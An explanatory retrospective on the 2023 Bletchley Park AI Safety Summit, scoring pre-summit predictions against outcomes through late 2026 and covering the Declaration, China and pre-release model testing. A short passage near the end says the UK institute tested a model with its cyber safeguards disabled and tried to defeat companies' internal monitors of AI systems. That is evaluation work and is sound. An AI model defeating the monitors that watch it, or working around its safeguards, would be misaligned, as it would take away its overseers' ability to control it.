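# What people expected of the 2023 Bletchley Park AI summit, and what had come of it by the end of 2026

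## What was the summit for, and how can predictions about it be scored?

The AI Safety Summit was the first global summit on the safety of artificial intelligence. The British government hosted it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house in Milton Keynes where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The summit focused on the risks of "frontier AI", the government's term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the best ones at the time.

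Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023, during a visit to Washington. A week earlier, dozens of experts had warned that AI might endanger humanity as pandemics and nuclear weapons do, and in May Sunak had met the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, in Downing Street. The UK government promised in its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, that the summit would "agree safety measures to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks". According to ITV's *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023), Sunak also wanted a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

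Sunak set out the reasoning for the summit in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) on 26 October. He argued that only the companies building AI were testing whether it was safe, and that they should not be "marking their own homework". He also argued that governments could not act together without a shared understanding of the risks, which they lacked.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists guests from 27 governments besides the host, including China's, as well as 40 companies and industry bodies, 46 universities, institutes and civil society groups, and seven international organisations. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reports that half of these 40 companies and industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States. The government had planned for around 100 people and afterwards counted about 150.

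The first day had eight round-table discussions, which the organisers had listed in a programme published on 16 October. Four covered risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability, loss of human control, and the effects of AI on society. The other four covered what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do about those risks. On the second day Sunak met a smaller group of governments, companies and experts, while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, met ministers from other countries.

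Ministers listed most of the results a week later in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The main ones were these:

- Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI risk.
- Some of the countries and companies present agreed that governments would test the next generation of models before release.
- Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced one of its own.
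- Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI.
- Seven developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had published their safety policies just before the summit.
- South Korea agreed to co-host a short virtual summit within six months, and France a full one a year later.
- Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others announced £80 million for AI work in Africa.

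### Five objectives, none of them a prediction

Whether that amounts to success depends on what one holds it against. The obvious candidate is the set of five objectives that the UK government published on 4 September 2023:

1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act on them;
2. a process for continued international collaboration on frontier AI safety;
3. measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer;
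4. areas where countries might do safety research together, such as evaluating what models can do and developing new standards;
5. a showcase of the good that safely developed AI could do around the world.

These are aims. The government did not say that a shared understanding would exist by a certain date, and its announcement only listed objectives "to be progressed". The wording is also loose enough that officials could identify "areas for potential collaboration" in an afternoon. The June talk of a global regulator is easier to score, because that regulator either exists in Britain or does not. Critics who measure the summit against the June talk will therefore be disappointed, while officials using the September objectives will almost certainly judge it a success.

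Even the official material varied in tone. The UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) says the summit "will see coordinated action to agree a set of rapid, targeted measures", which reads like a forecast. The government's introduction for participants, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), is more cautiously worded and calls the summit "only the beginning of a global process".

### Four groups and their quarrels

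The people who publicly predicted what would come of the summit fall roughly into four groups. The first is officials, meaning the ministers, diplomats and advisers who organised or attended it. The second is journalists and think-tank policy analysts, who both judged the summit as a piece of diplomacy. The third is safety researchers, who study how advanced AI might cause large-scale harm, and campaigners who share their worry. The fourth is sceptics, who doubted that this summit, with this focus, was worth holding, though many of them worried a good deal about AI.

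People disagreed mostly about which dangers heads of government should focus on. Officials had chosen two, deliberate misuse and loss of control, and left bias, misinformation and job losses mainly to other forums. Safety researchers broadly approved of the choice but feared that the response would be too weak. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, by Garfinkel and Heim, grouped the many suggestions from an expert workshop into six categories, ranging from joint statements by states to first steps toward new international institutions. PauseAI (2023) campaigned for a halt to dangerous AI development and protested at Bletchley Park on the opening day.

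Sceptics thought the choice of subject was a mistake. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that left existing models out of governance. Others suspected that the companies liked the term for that reason.

The groups also disagreed about how much talk is worth without laws to back it, and the journalists disagreed about this among themselves. TIME headlined its article on the two-day summit *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, while ITPro's headline was *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*.

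### How to score an expectation

Sunak's speech of 26 October shows why statements have to be sorted by kind before they are scored. His promise to "push hard" for the first international statement on the risks of AI was an aim, and someone who misses an aim may have been unlucky or outvoted without having misjudged anything. He also warned that if governments got this wrong, AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build. A warning is harder still to score, because if governments listen and the harm never comes, the person who gave it may have been right all along. Only a forecast, a plain statement that something will or will not happen, can be wrong in the ordinary sense.

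Scoring a prediction also requires the speaker, the date and the exact words, because goals can drift. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, wrote just after the summit that the team had started with four goals and achieved all four: a consensus on risk, government testing of models, partnerships with other governments on that testing, and a date for the next summit. Those are sensible goals, but they are more specific than September's five objectives and leave out the showcase of AI for good. The team may have worked to these four all along, but an outsider can only score what somebody put on the record beforehand.

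The scorer should then decide what evidence would settle the matter before looking at the outcome. Signed texts, statutes, budgets and published test results are better evidence than anyone's assessment of their own work. After the summit, Lennart Heim, co-author of the workshop list, declared its outcomes met. That may well have been right, but it was another self-assessment.

Each expectation then gets one of four verdicts. It is *borne out* if the thing happened as worded, and *partly borne out* if it happened in a weaker form or only in part. It is *not borne out* if the time for it passed without it happening, or if the opposite occurred. It is *not yet decidable* if its deadline is after December 2026 or if nobody has yet produced the evidence that would settle it.

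Few of these sources set a deadline. One that does is Gill (2023), *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Gill wrote that the gamble would have paid off if "in three years' time" Britain stood at the forefront of an international network and secretariat modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that assesses climate science for governments. Gill did not predict that this would happen, but the condition is specific enough to check against the facts as of October 2026.

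The last step, separate from checking whether a prediction came true, is to judge whether the summit caused the outcome. If a prediction came true for unrelated reasons, credit should go to the forecaster and not to the summit.

### Where the scoring gets hard

Vague statements are the most common problem, since almost nothing can refute them. Even questions on forecasting websites, where people attach probabilities to defined events, can be vague. The Metaculus question *Will top institutions participating in the UK's global AI Safety Summit make ...* drew 43 forecasters. To count, the institutions' commitments had to be "concrete and meaningful" and had to advance AI safety. Metaculus resolved the question as No, although ministers were by then telling Parliament that companies had agreed to let outsiders test their next models, which a reasonable person might call concrete. The answer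 depends on how one interprets "concrete and meaningful". Judging the forecasters also requires the odds they gave before the summit opened.

A second Metaculus question didn't rely on adjectives and could be scored by counting. In December 2023, RyanBeck (2023), in *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies in advance ...*, asked how many of the seven companies would state before 2025 that they intended to follow the G7's new code of conduct for AI developers. The answer was one. The 15 forecasters gave that answer a 99% probability when the question closed, but by then the year was over and there was little left to predict. The question came after the summit and concerned a different agreement, so it doesn't test anyone's foresight about Bletchley.

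Manifold, a play-money prediction market, seems to have had no market on the outcome of Bletchley. A small one on the 2025 Paris summit, *Will the AI Safety summit in France of 2025 weaken AI Safety commitments?*, at one point gave a 56% chance of Yes. The question was vague, and the attempt to make it exact led to a strange rule. If Paris produced no commitments, the answer was Yes unless the most-read mainstream article on the summit described work on extreme risks in a positive or neutral way.

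*AI safety forecasting questions* (December 2023) proposes a more honest remedy, a panel called a "resolution council" that would use its judgement to settle questions that no public source can settle. Several of the verdicts on Bletchley also rest on judgement, and the most one can ask is that readers can inspect the reasons.

Some outcomes are not recorded in any document. An analyst at the Carnegie Endowment (2023) thought the relationships and trust built around the summit were "arguably just as consequential" as the announcements. Many of the digital ministers, often the first in their countries to hold such a post, were meeting the others for the first time. The analyst may be right, but this kind of outcome is nearly impossible to score, because good relations between ministers leave no particular trace when things go well.

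Striking predictions are more likely to survive in the record because reporters quote them. A diplomat who expected two days of useful, forgettable talk was not going to make the front page. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, said at the time that people on all sides agreed far more than their arguments on Twitter suggested. If he was right, the surviving quotations exaggerate the distance between the groups, and a score based on famous predictions depends as much on what the press chose to quote as on any group's judgement.

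The last difficulty is that the summit coincided with other events. On Monday 30 October, two days before it opened, President Biden issued an executive order under which AI developers had to give the US government the results of their safety tests. The same day, the G7 group of large advanced economies issued its code of conduct. In opening remarks at Bletchley, Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced the American safety institute. ITPro saw the announcement as a chance for Washington to promote its own agenda. LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit* says that war in the Middle East had also taken up world leaders' attention.

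So when a company later opened its models to government testers, or a government set up an institute, the push could have come from Washington, from the G7 or from Bletchley. The British government commissioned Bengio's report and announced it at the summit, so there is little doubt that the report came from Bletchley. The seven company policies also have a clear origin, because Britain had published a guide to good practice and the companies responded to it. The G7 code looks like a less likely source for those policies, since only one of the seven companies had publicly embraced it by the end of 2024 (though a company can follow a code without announcing it). The American institute is much harder to attribute. Bletchley gave Raimondo a place and a date to announce it, but an administration that had just issued a sweeping order on AI safety might have built such a body anyway.

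Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) are more confident in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. They credit the format and regular schedule of the meetings for the declaration, the company commitments made at the next summit in Seoul, and the scientific report. Their co-authors include Bengio, who chaired the report, and Garfinkel, who helped draw up the 2023 wish list. They have inside knowledge of the meetings, but also a stake in how the summits are judged. Their claim is a good starting point, but it needs to be weighed against what Washington and the G7 were doing anyway.

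### One forecast scored in full

Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, published *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) on 26 October, the day of Sunak's speech and six days before the summit. The comment states, "The summit will not deliver an agreed new international regulatory framework."

That is a forecast, with no "should" or "unless", and because it concerns only the summit, it could be scored on the evening of 2 November. The one loose term is "international regulatory framework", which Chatham House's examples help define. The comment discusses the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors access to nuclear materials, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which checks the rules that states enforce and certifies those that comply. It treats the IPCC differently, as a source of non-binding advice.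 A framework in this sense therefore needs rules that states have agreed on and some way to check that states or their companies follow them.

The evidence should be what the participants had agreed to by the end of the second day. The best single record is the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). A host's own account would normally be a reason for caution, but here it helps, because the British government would certainly have announced any binding international rules it had secured.

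It announced nothing of the kind, and the declaration was non-binding. Several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would need a legal footing "in due course". The summary lists this among more ambitious policies for future sessions, along with the idea that developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it. Many participants also thought countries' rules could work together without being uniform, and they described their own arrangements, including the EU's AI Act, the American executive order and China's governance framework.

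The agreement on testing comes closest to a regulatory framework, but it falls well short of Chatham House's own examples of one. Countries promised to develop testing "depending on their circumstances", and companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models, but neither side accepted a penalty or a common standard. Forrester's *The UK AI Safety Summit Was Both A Success And A Missed Opportunity* points out that China did not join.

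The forecast was clearly *borne out*, but it was a fairly safe one because the host did not want the outcome it ruled out. Chatham House itself observed that the summit was not seeking a definitive regime, and Sunak said in his speech the same day that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". The forecast looks a little bolder given the talk in June of a global regulator, and it was of some use as a correction for readers who remembered that talk. The question of attribution hardly arises, since there is no outcome to credit to anyone.

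In the same comment, Chatham House wrote that the summit and the new institute "can be a success if" they establish a shared understanding of major risks, help governments to fill gaps in their knowledge, and start a process that gives due weight to countries without much AI capacity of their own. These are useful tests, but they are not forecasts, because Chatham House did not say that the summit would pass them.

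The verdict also doesn't extend beyond November 2023. The comment left open that the process might "eventually agree some kind of governance" and gave no date. A treaty from elsewhere would not count against the forecast either, and the Council of Europe was already negotiating one on AI and human rights when the delegates met. In mid-2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 5% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence before 2030, and a 42% chance that there would be an international agency to oversee transformative AI by then.

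## Did governments agree on more than broad principles, and did China's signature matter?

Chatham House had ruled out the prospect of binding international rules, but governments could still have agreed on specific, non-binding commitments, such as a common list of dangerous abilities or a date by which everyone would test for them. Jeremy Wright, a Conservative MP and former digital minister, doubted they would get that far, guessing in Wired in October 2023 that consensus would form "only around the broadest of principles". His forecast was slightly bolder than Chatham House's because the government was promising "rapid, targeted measures" at the time.

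### What the treaty campaigners asked for

Some safety campaigners wanted a treaty. The signatories of *Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter that appeared shortly before the summit, asked for four things:

- a worldwide limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train a single model, with a procedure for lowering it over time;
- a "CERN for AI Safety", where countries would pool money and expertise for safety research;
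- access to safe models through APIs, the interfaces that let other software use a model, so that fewer developers would feel they had to race;
- a commission to monitor whether countries comply.

The limit has to fall because better algorithms let developers build equally capable systems with less computation, so a fixed limit would constrain developers less every year.

The campaign also wanted governments to set up a working group at the summit to draft a blueprint, according to Content Engine's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty*, a press release for the letter. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Luke Muehlhauser, then a board member of Anthropic. Bengio's own comment was milder than the letter. He asked governments to agree that companies building systems above some level of computing power "should be demonstrably safe", which sounds more like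 a condition for a licence than a ban.

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind that spring's open letter for a pause in AI development, also wanted a working group, in its case to plan a new global agency. Its *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* also listed national measures, including compulsory independent audits before release, monitoring of large concentrations of computing power, and limits on open-source models above a certain capability. On the opening day of the summit, Miotti (2023) proposed a draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The treaty would mainly ban the development of systems above an agreed computing threshold, and it also called for emergency response plans and negotiations on an agency to enforce the ban.

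The governments at Bletchley took up none of the limits in these demands and set up no working group on a treaty. Campaigners have kept proposing treaties since. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviewed proposals made from 2023 on and added another. In September 2025, more than 200 politicians, Nobel laureates and other experts called for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). With less than four weeks left before that deadline, governments had not reached one. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI and human rights for signature in 2024, but it contains no limit on computing power.

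### What the Bletchley Declaration contains

The UK government published the full text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The first two paragraphs are mostly about benefits, from health and education to clean energy, and the principle that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". The third covers familiar concerns such as bias, privacy, fairness and deceptive content. The governments called all of these "critically important", but they only welcomed work on them in other forums and promised no specific action of their own.

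The declaration's fourth paragraph made the summit unusual. In it the governments said that frontier AI could cause substantial harm if people misused it on purpose, or if developers failed to keep it under control because its behaviour departed from what humans intend. They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they added that frontier systems might make disinformation worse. They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and said there was reason to worry before any had happened because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their abilities hard to predict.

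After describing the risks, the governments set out what they would do, using the verb "resolve" four times. They resolved to work together on the whole range of AI risks through existing forums, to intensify cooperation on frontier risks and include more countries, to support an international network of research on frontier safety, and to continue both a global dialogue and that research. A country could meet all four commitments by sending officials to meetings and funding some scientists.

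The declaration qualifies even these promises. "As appropriate" or "where appropriate" appears five times, and two passages allow for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The joint agenda near the end combines a shared scientific understanding of the risks with "respective risk-based policies", and the word "respective" leaves each country to write its own.

The declaration also places no obligations on companies. In it, the governments affirm that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and "encourage" everyone relevant to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous abilities.

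The omissions matter as much as the contents:

- **Definitions.** The governments measured the frontier against "today's most advanced models". If "today" means November 2023, a large number of models now qualify, including many that nobody would call advanced. If it means the day on which one reads the text, only a handful ever do.
- **Thresholds.** The governments did not say how capable or how dangerous a model must be before anyone should act, and they did not mention computing power at all.
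- **Deadlines.** The only date for anything is in the last sentence, where the governments "look forward to meeting again in 2024".
- **Enforcement.** There is no secretariat, no duty to report and no penalty.

The declaration also leaves out military uses of AI. It ends with a list of "countries represented" and has no signatures, although almost everyone calls these countries signatories. New Zealand joined them in October 2024.

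Wright's forecast is *borne out*, though there is a decent case for marking it down. "The broadest of principles" would better describe a text that only called for AI to be safe and fair. It was harder to get 28 governments and the EU to write that humans might lose control of AI and that the harm might be catastrophic. I would not dispute the view of an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, who called the summit's progress "nothing less than a major diplomatic achievement" and pointed to the agreement of China, Brazil, India and Indonesia as well as the Western powers.

 

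However, the governments agreed only on very broad principles for what to do about the risks. A journalist quoted in The Guardian's *Sunak, Musk and AI* described the agreed framework as "all very high level at the moment", which is close to what Wright had expected. The next day, a smaller group agreed on something more specific about testing models, but most of the countries at the summit took no part.

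### Did later laws borrow the wording?

Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro just after the summit that the Declaration "isn't going to have any real impact on how AI is regulated", because the EU, the United States and the G7 already had their own rules or codes under way.

The best evidence against Bennett is in the EU's AI Act. Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, lists dangers that "international approaches" have identified, starting with intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The phrase about control appears word for word in the Declaration. EU negotiators reached their political deal on the Act in December 2023, five weeks after Bletchley, so they could have taken the phrase from the Declaration. The Act also defines "high-impact capabilities" as those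 that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. The Declaration describes frontier AI in similar terms, but the British government was already using that wording before the summit, so the drafters could have found it elsewhere.

A phrase in a recital imposes no duties. The articles bind developers, and they presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations and provide for fines. The Declaration has no comparable threshold or penalties. Bennett's forecast is therefore *borne out*, though the one borrowed phrase counts against it.

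Bletchley's terms may have spread further through the scientific report that Britain commissioned there. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion among policy specialists in July 2026. Participants noted that the scientific report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law, and that California's rules on reporting AI incidents draw on the report. The report has therefore had some influence on regulation, though little of it can be attributed to the Declaration.

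### The quarrel over inviting China

Sunak's decision to invite China was the most contested part of the guest list. Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, asked him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing regards AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security. On this view, a Chinese promise about safe AI is worth little, and the invitation gives respectability to a government that uses AI to watch its own citizens.

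Sunak replied in his speech of 26 October that any serious strategy for AI had to at least try to engage the leading AI powers. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made the argument more fully in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He accepted that the concerns about Chinese surveillance were legitimate. But he argued that principles could not be called global without Beijing's signature, and that keeping China out of the room "would do nothing to prevent or slow down" its development of AI.

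Before the summit, Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, had a more practical worry, that China might not come at all. Chinese scientists, at least, had shown some interest in the subject. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* describes a meeting, held with the Ditchley Foundation in England, at which researchers from both sides worked out a common position on the risks. However, scientists do not speak for their governments, least of all in China.

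Truss and Martin were partly arguing about different questions, since she was concerned with whether Beijing could be trusted and he with whether an agreement could be global without it. The organisers let China attend part of the event, which limited both what China could learn and what anyone could agree with it.

### China at Bletchley and at the later summits

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, who spoke in the opening session. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent also attended. Wu and others called for a framework for sharing safety research, ITPro reported, but the summit ended without firm plans for one.

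The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists leaders from ten countries and the EU at the second day's session on testing, but none from China. They met executives from ten AI businesses, all of them American, British or French. Seventeen other countries that had agreed the Declaration were also missing, including India and Brazil, so this was not a snub aimed at Beijing alone. Still, China was one of the two countries building the most powerful models, and it had no part in the session that dealt with the summit's most concrete business.

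"China will sign" is *borne out*, and Kleinman's worry did not come true. However, signing committed China to little. The Declaration did not require it to change any law or open up any laboratory, and two weeks earlier Xi Jinping had announced China's own Global AI Governance Initiative, which also included language about keeping AI under human control. According to BusinessLIVE's *The world awakes to dangers of AI* (2023), the historian Yuval Noah Harari thought China's signature was perhaps "the most encouraging or hopeful thing" about the Declaration, because it would be extremely difficult to rein in the most dangerous kinds of AI without global cooperation.

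Chinese officials took part in the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but China did not join the 27 countries and the EU that agreed the ministers' statement there. China signed the final statement at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain, the host of Bletchley, refused to. Both China and the United States endorsed the declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

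China did not join the Seoul ministers' text, the most specific of the four, which committed them to work on thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI. That would fit a government that is happy to endorse principles but wary of anything that might lead to inspection. Four texts are too few to prove this, and China wasn't the only large power to sign selectively, since the United States refused to sign in Paris.

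### A Chinese organisation

Meanwhile China was setting up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at that year's meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. On 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony, though WAICO is not part of the UN system.

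China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders. Xi also promised 5,000 training places over five years. In early November China became the first country to ratify the agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). By then the Chinese foreign ministry put the number of founding members at 38 and said the organisation focused on practical cooperation and helping poorer countries build their AI abilities, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

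The stated aims include making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion among specialists, who noted that no Western and few African countries had taken part and said the launch was more about appearances than clear commitments. The specialists thought China has so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

WAICO's membership overlaps with Bletchley's, so it is not quite a Chinese club set up against a Western one. Brazil and Indonesia agreed the Bletchley Declaration and also helped found WAICO. Kazakhstan, another founder, joined Pax Silica in June 2026, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI. Some of the specialists feared that WAICO and Pax Silica together would make people think of AI governance as a contest between two blocs, though several governments evidently prefer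 to belong to both.

WAICO counts against the hope that signing at Bletchley would draw China into the arrangements that grew out of the summit. In the Declaration, the governments said they would cooperate through "existing international fora" and future safety summits. China kept attending the summits, but it put its main diplomatic effort into a forum that it hosts and that does not include the United States.

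### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The most substantial cooperation since 2023 has been directly between the American and Chinese governments. On 15 November 2023, less than two weeks after Bletchley, Joe Biden and Xi agreed in California that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Those officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

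The talks resumed in earnest under Donald Trump in 2026. After Trump visited Beijing in May, specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw only uncertain promise in the new channels for dialogue. By July the two governments were planning their first official AI talks of the Trump presidency. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators took the American interest as a sign that the United States feared China was pulling ahead.

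In September, when Xi came to Washington, the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.

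Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave more detail of the plan on 10 November, saying the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Britain had kept China away from that subject at Bletchley. But a week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The Declaration has a similar gap, because the governments agreed that some AI is dangerous without saying how dangerous it must be before anyone acts.

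Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This appears to go further than the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but how much further is unclear because Bessent described the scope in two very different ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring to "any military decisions" at one point and "major" military operations at another.

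The leaders remained far apart on wider rules. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that disputes over AI chips also continued. Days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

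The expectation that China's signature would lead to cooperation has been *partly borne out*. China and the United States have agreed on a channel for incidents and on human involvement in military decisions, and they have at least planned to compare testing methods. These steps would have pleased a hopeful observer in 2023. But most of them are still only announcements, and China is not part of any shared testing system or any treaty limiting advanced AI.

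The case for crediting Bletchley with later agreements between the US and China is weaker still. The California agreement came so soon after the summit that Bletchley might have helped, but diplomats prepare such meetings over months, and the two governments had their own reasons to talk. The 2026 agreements came out of a bilateral bargain that also covered tariffs, coal and chip exports, and the treasury secretary spoke for them on the American side. Bletchley showed that Chinese and American officials could endorse the same sentence about catastrophic risk on behalf of their countries, but there is little evidence that the later talks depended on it.

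## Did AI companies let governments test models before release?

The Declaration left open who should examine new AI models before their public release. A smaller group, without China, took up that question on the summit's second day. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies to test new models together before release. He added that Britain's new AI Safety Institute (AISI) would work to have its tests ready for the models due for deployment in 2024.

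A week earlier, Sunak had claimed that the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models" and that no other country could say the same. Outsiders had little means of checking this. TIME pointed out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had agreed to "early or priority access" in June 2023, and that Sunak did not explain what the November agreement added.

Wired doubted that American firms would give valuable information to a British body. The doubt was reasonable, because an unreleased model is among a developer's most valuable secrets and Britain had no law requiring American companies to show theirs to anyone. There were also reports of a plan for a register of frontier models, from which governments could presumably have learned which models existed and who was building them.

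### What the two sides agreed

The UK government published the agreement the same day in a chair's statement. Ten countries and the European Union backed it: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

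Their undertakings were modest:

- Developers acknowledged a responsibility to devise and run safety tests and to find technical means of reducing the risks.
- Governments recognised a growing role in making sure that outsiders also test frontier models, both before and after deployment.
- Governments planned to pay for testing capacity of their own and to share results with countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so safely.
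- Governments also planned to exchange staff and work towards shared methods and, "in due course", shared standards.

No company promised in the statement to give a model to any government. The statement has no minimum testing period, no rule about what happens if a test goes badly, and no register. Sunak described it more boldly in the UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, calling it a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would test models together. In the same press release, Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, warned that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

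In the statement, governments accepted a role in testing models "developed within their countries", working with other governments "as appropriate". This wording mattered a great deal because nearly all the leading models came from American companies. On a strict reading, the US government was mainly responsible for testing them, and Britain's part depended on what the US government thought appropriate. The statement added that this would not affect other governments' duty to protect their own citizens from models deployed in their countries, but a government without access to a model would have limited ability to do so.

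The companies' statements that day were just as careful. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* quotes the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection and OpenAI, and senior figures from Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. All welcomed the institute, and several said they looked forward to working with it, but none mentioned handing over a model.

Even the British side described the deal in two ways. In February 2024 Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released", according to Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*. Three months later UK AISI wrote only that 11 countries (counting the EU as one) and the leading companies had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations". The second version is closer to the text. Sunak and Hogarth both spoke as if there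 was a firmer understanding, and there may have been one at the summit, but if so nobody published it.

### What "access" can mean

TIME asked Sunak's office whether governments would receive a model's weights or just access through an API, and got no immediate reply. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and study its inner workings. A tester with only API access can send prompts and read the answers.

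The depth of API access can vary. A tester who gets the same version as a paying customer also gets the safeguards, which are the filters and training that make a model refuse dangerous requests. The tester can use that version to check whether the safeguards hold. To find out what the model could do if somebody got past them, the tester needs a version with the safeguards switched off, because a refusal reveals little about ability.

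AISI has had this deeper kind of access at least sometimes. In 2026, it tested Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, with the cyber safeguards disabled, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI has also tried to defeat the monitors that companies use internally to watch their AI systems, which requires much more cooperation from a company than an ordinary account does. AISI's late 2025 agreement with Google DeepMind included shared data, according to Beaumont's *Our 2025 year in review* (2025).

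The length of a test matters as well as its depth. A company that gives testers access two days before launch can truthfully say that its model was tested before release. In early 2024 Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI wanted to know how long AISI's tests would take, which was hard to answer. UK AISI found in 2026 that letting AI agents use more computing power changes both their measured ability and how difficult a task they can solve. A short test with little computing power can therefore miss dangerous abilities that a user with more time and computing power would find later.

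### Who may act on the results

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, in which the government had invested £100 million. The institute's stated mission was to keep Britain and humanity from being surprised by rapid advances in AI. Sunak promised to fund its work for the rest of the decade, and it got priority use of a new £300 million network of research computers.

UK AISI had only two dozen researchers in February 2024, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). By May, its technical team had more than 30 members. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no independent legal status, though ministers have talked of giving it one. Bloomberg has described it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models.

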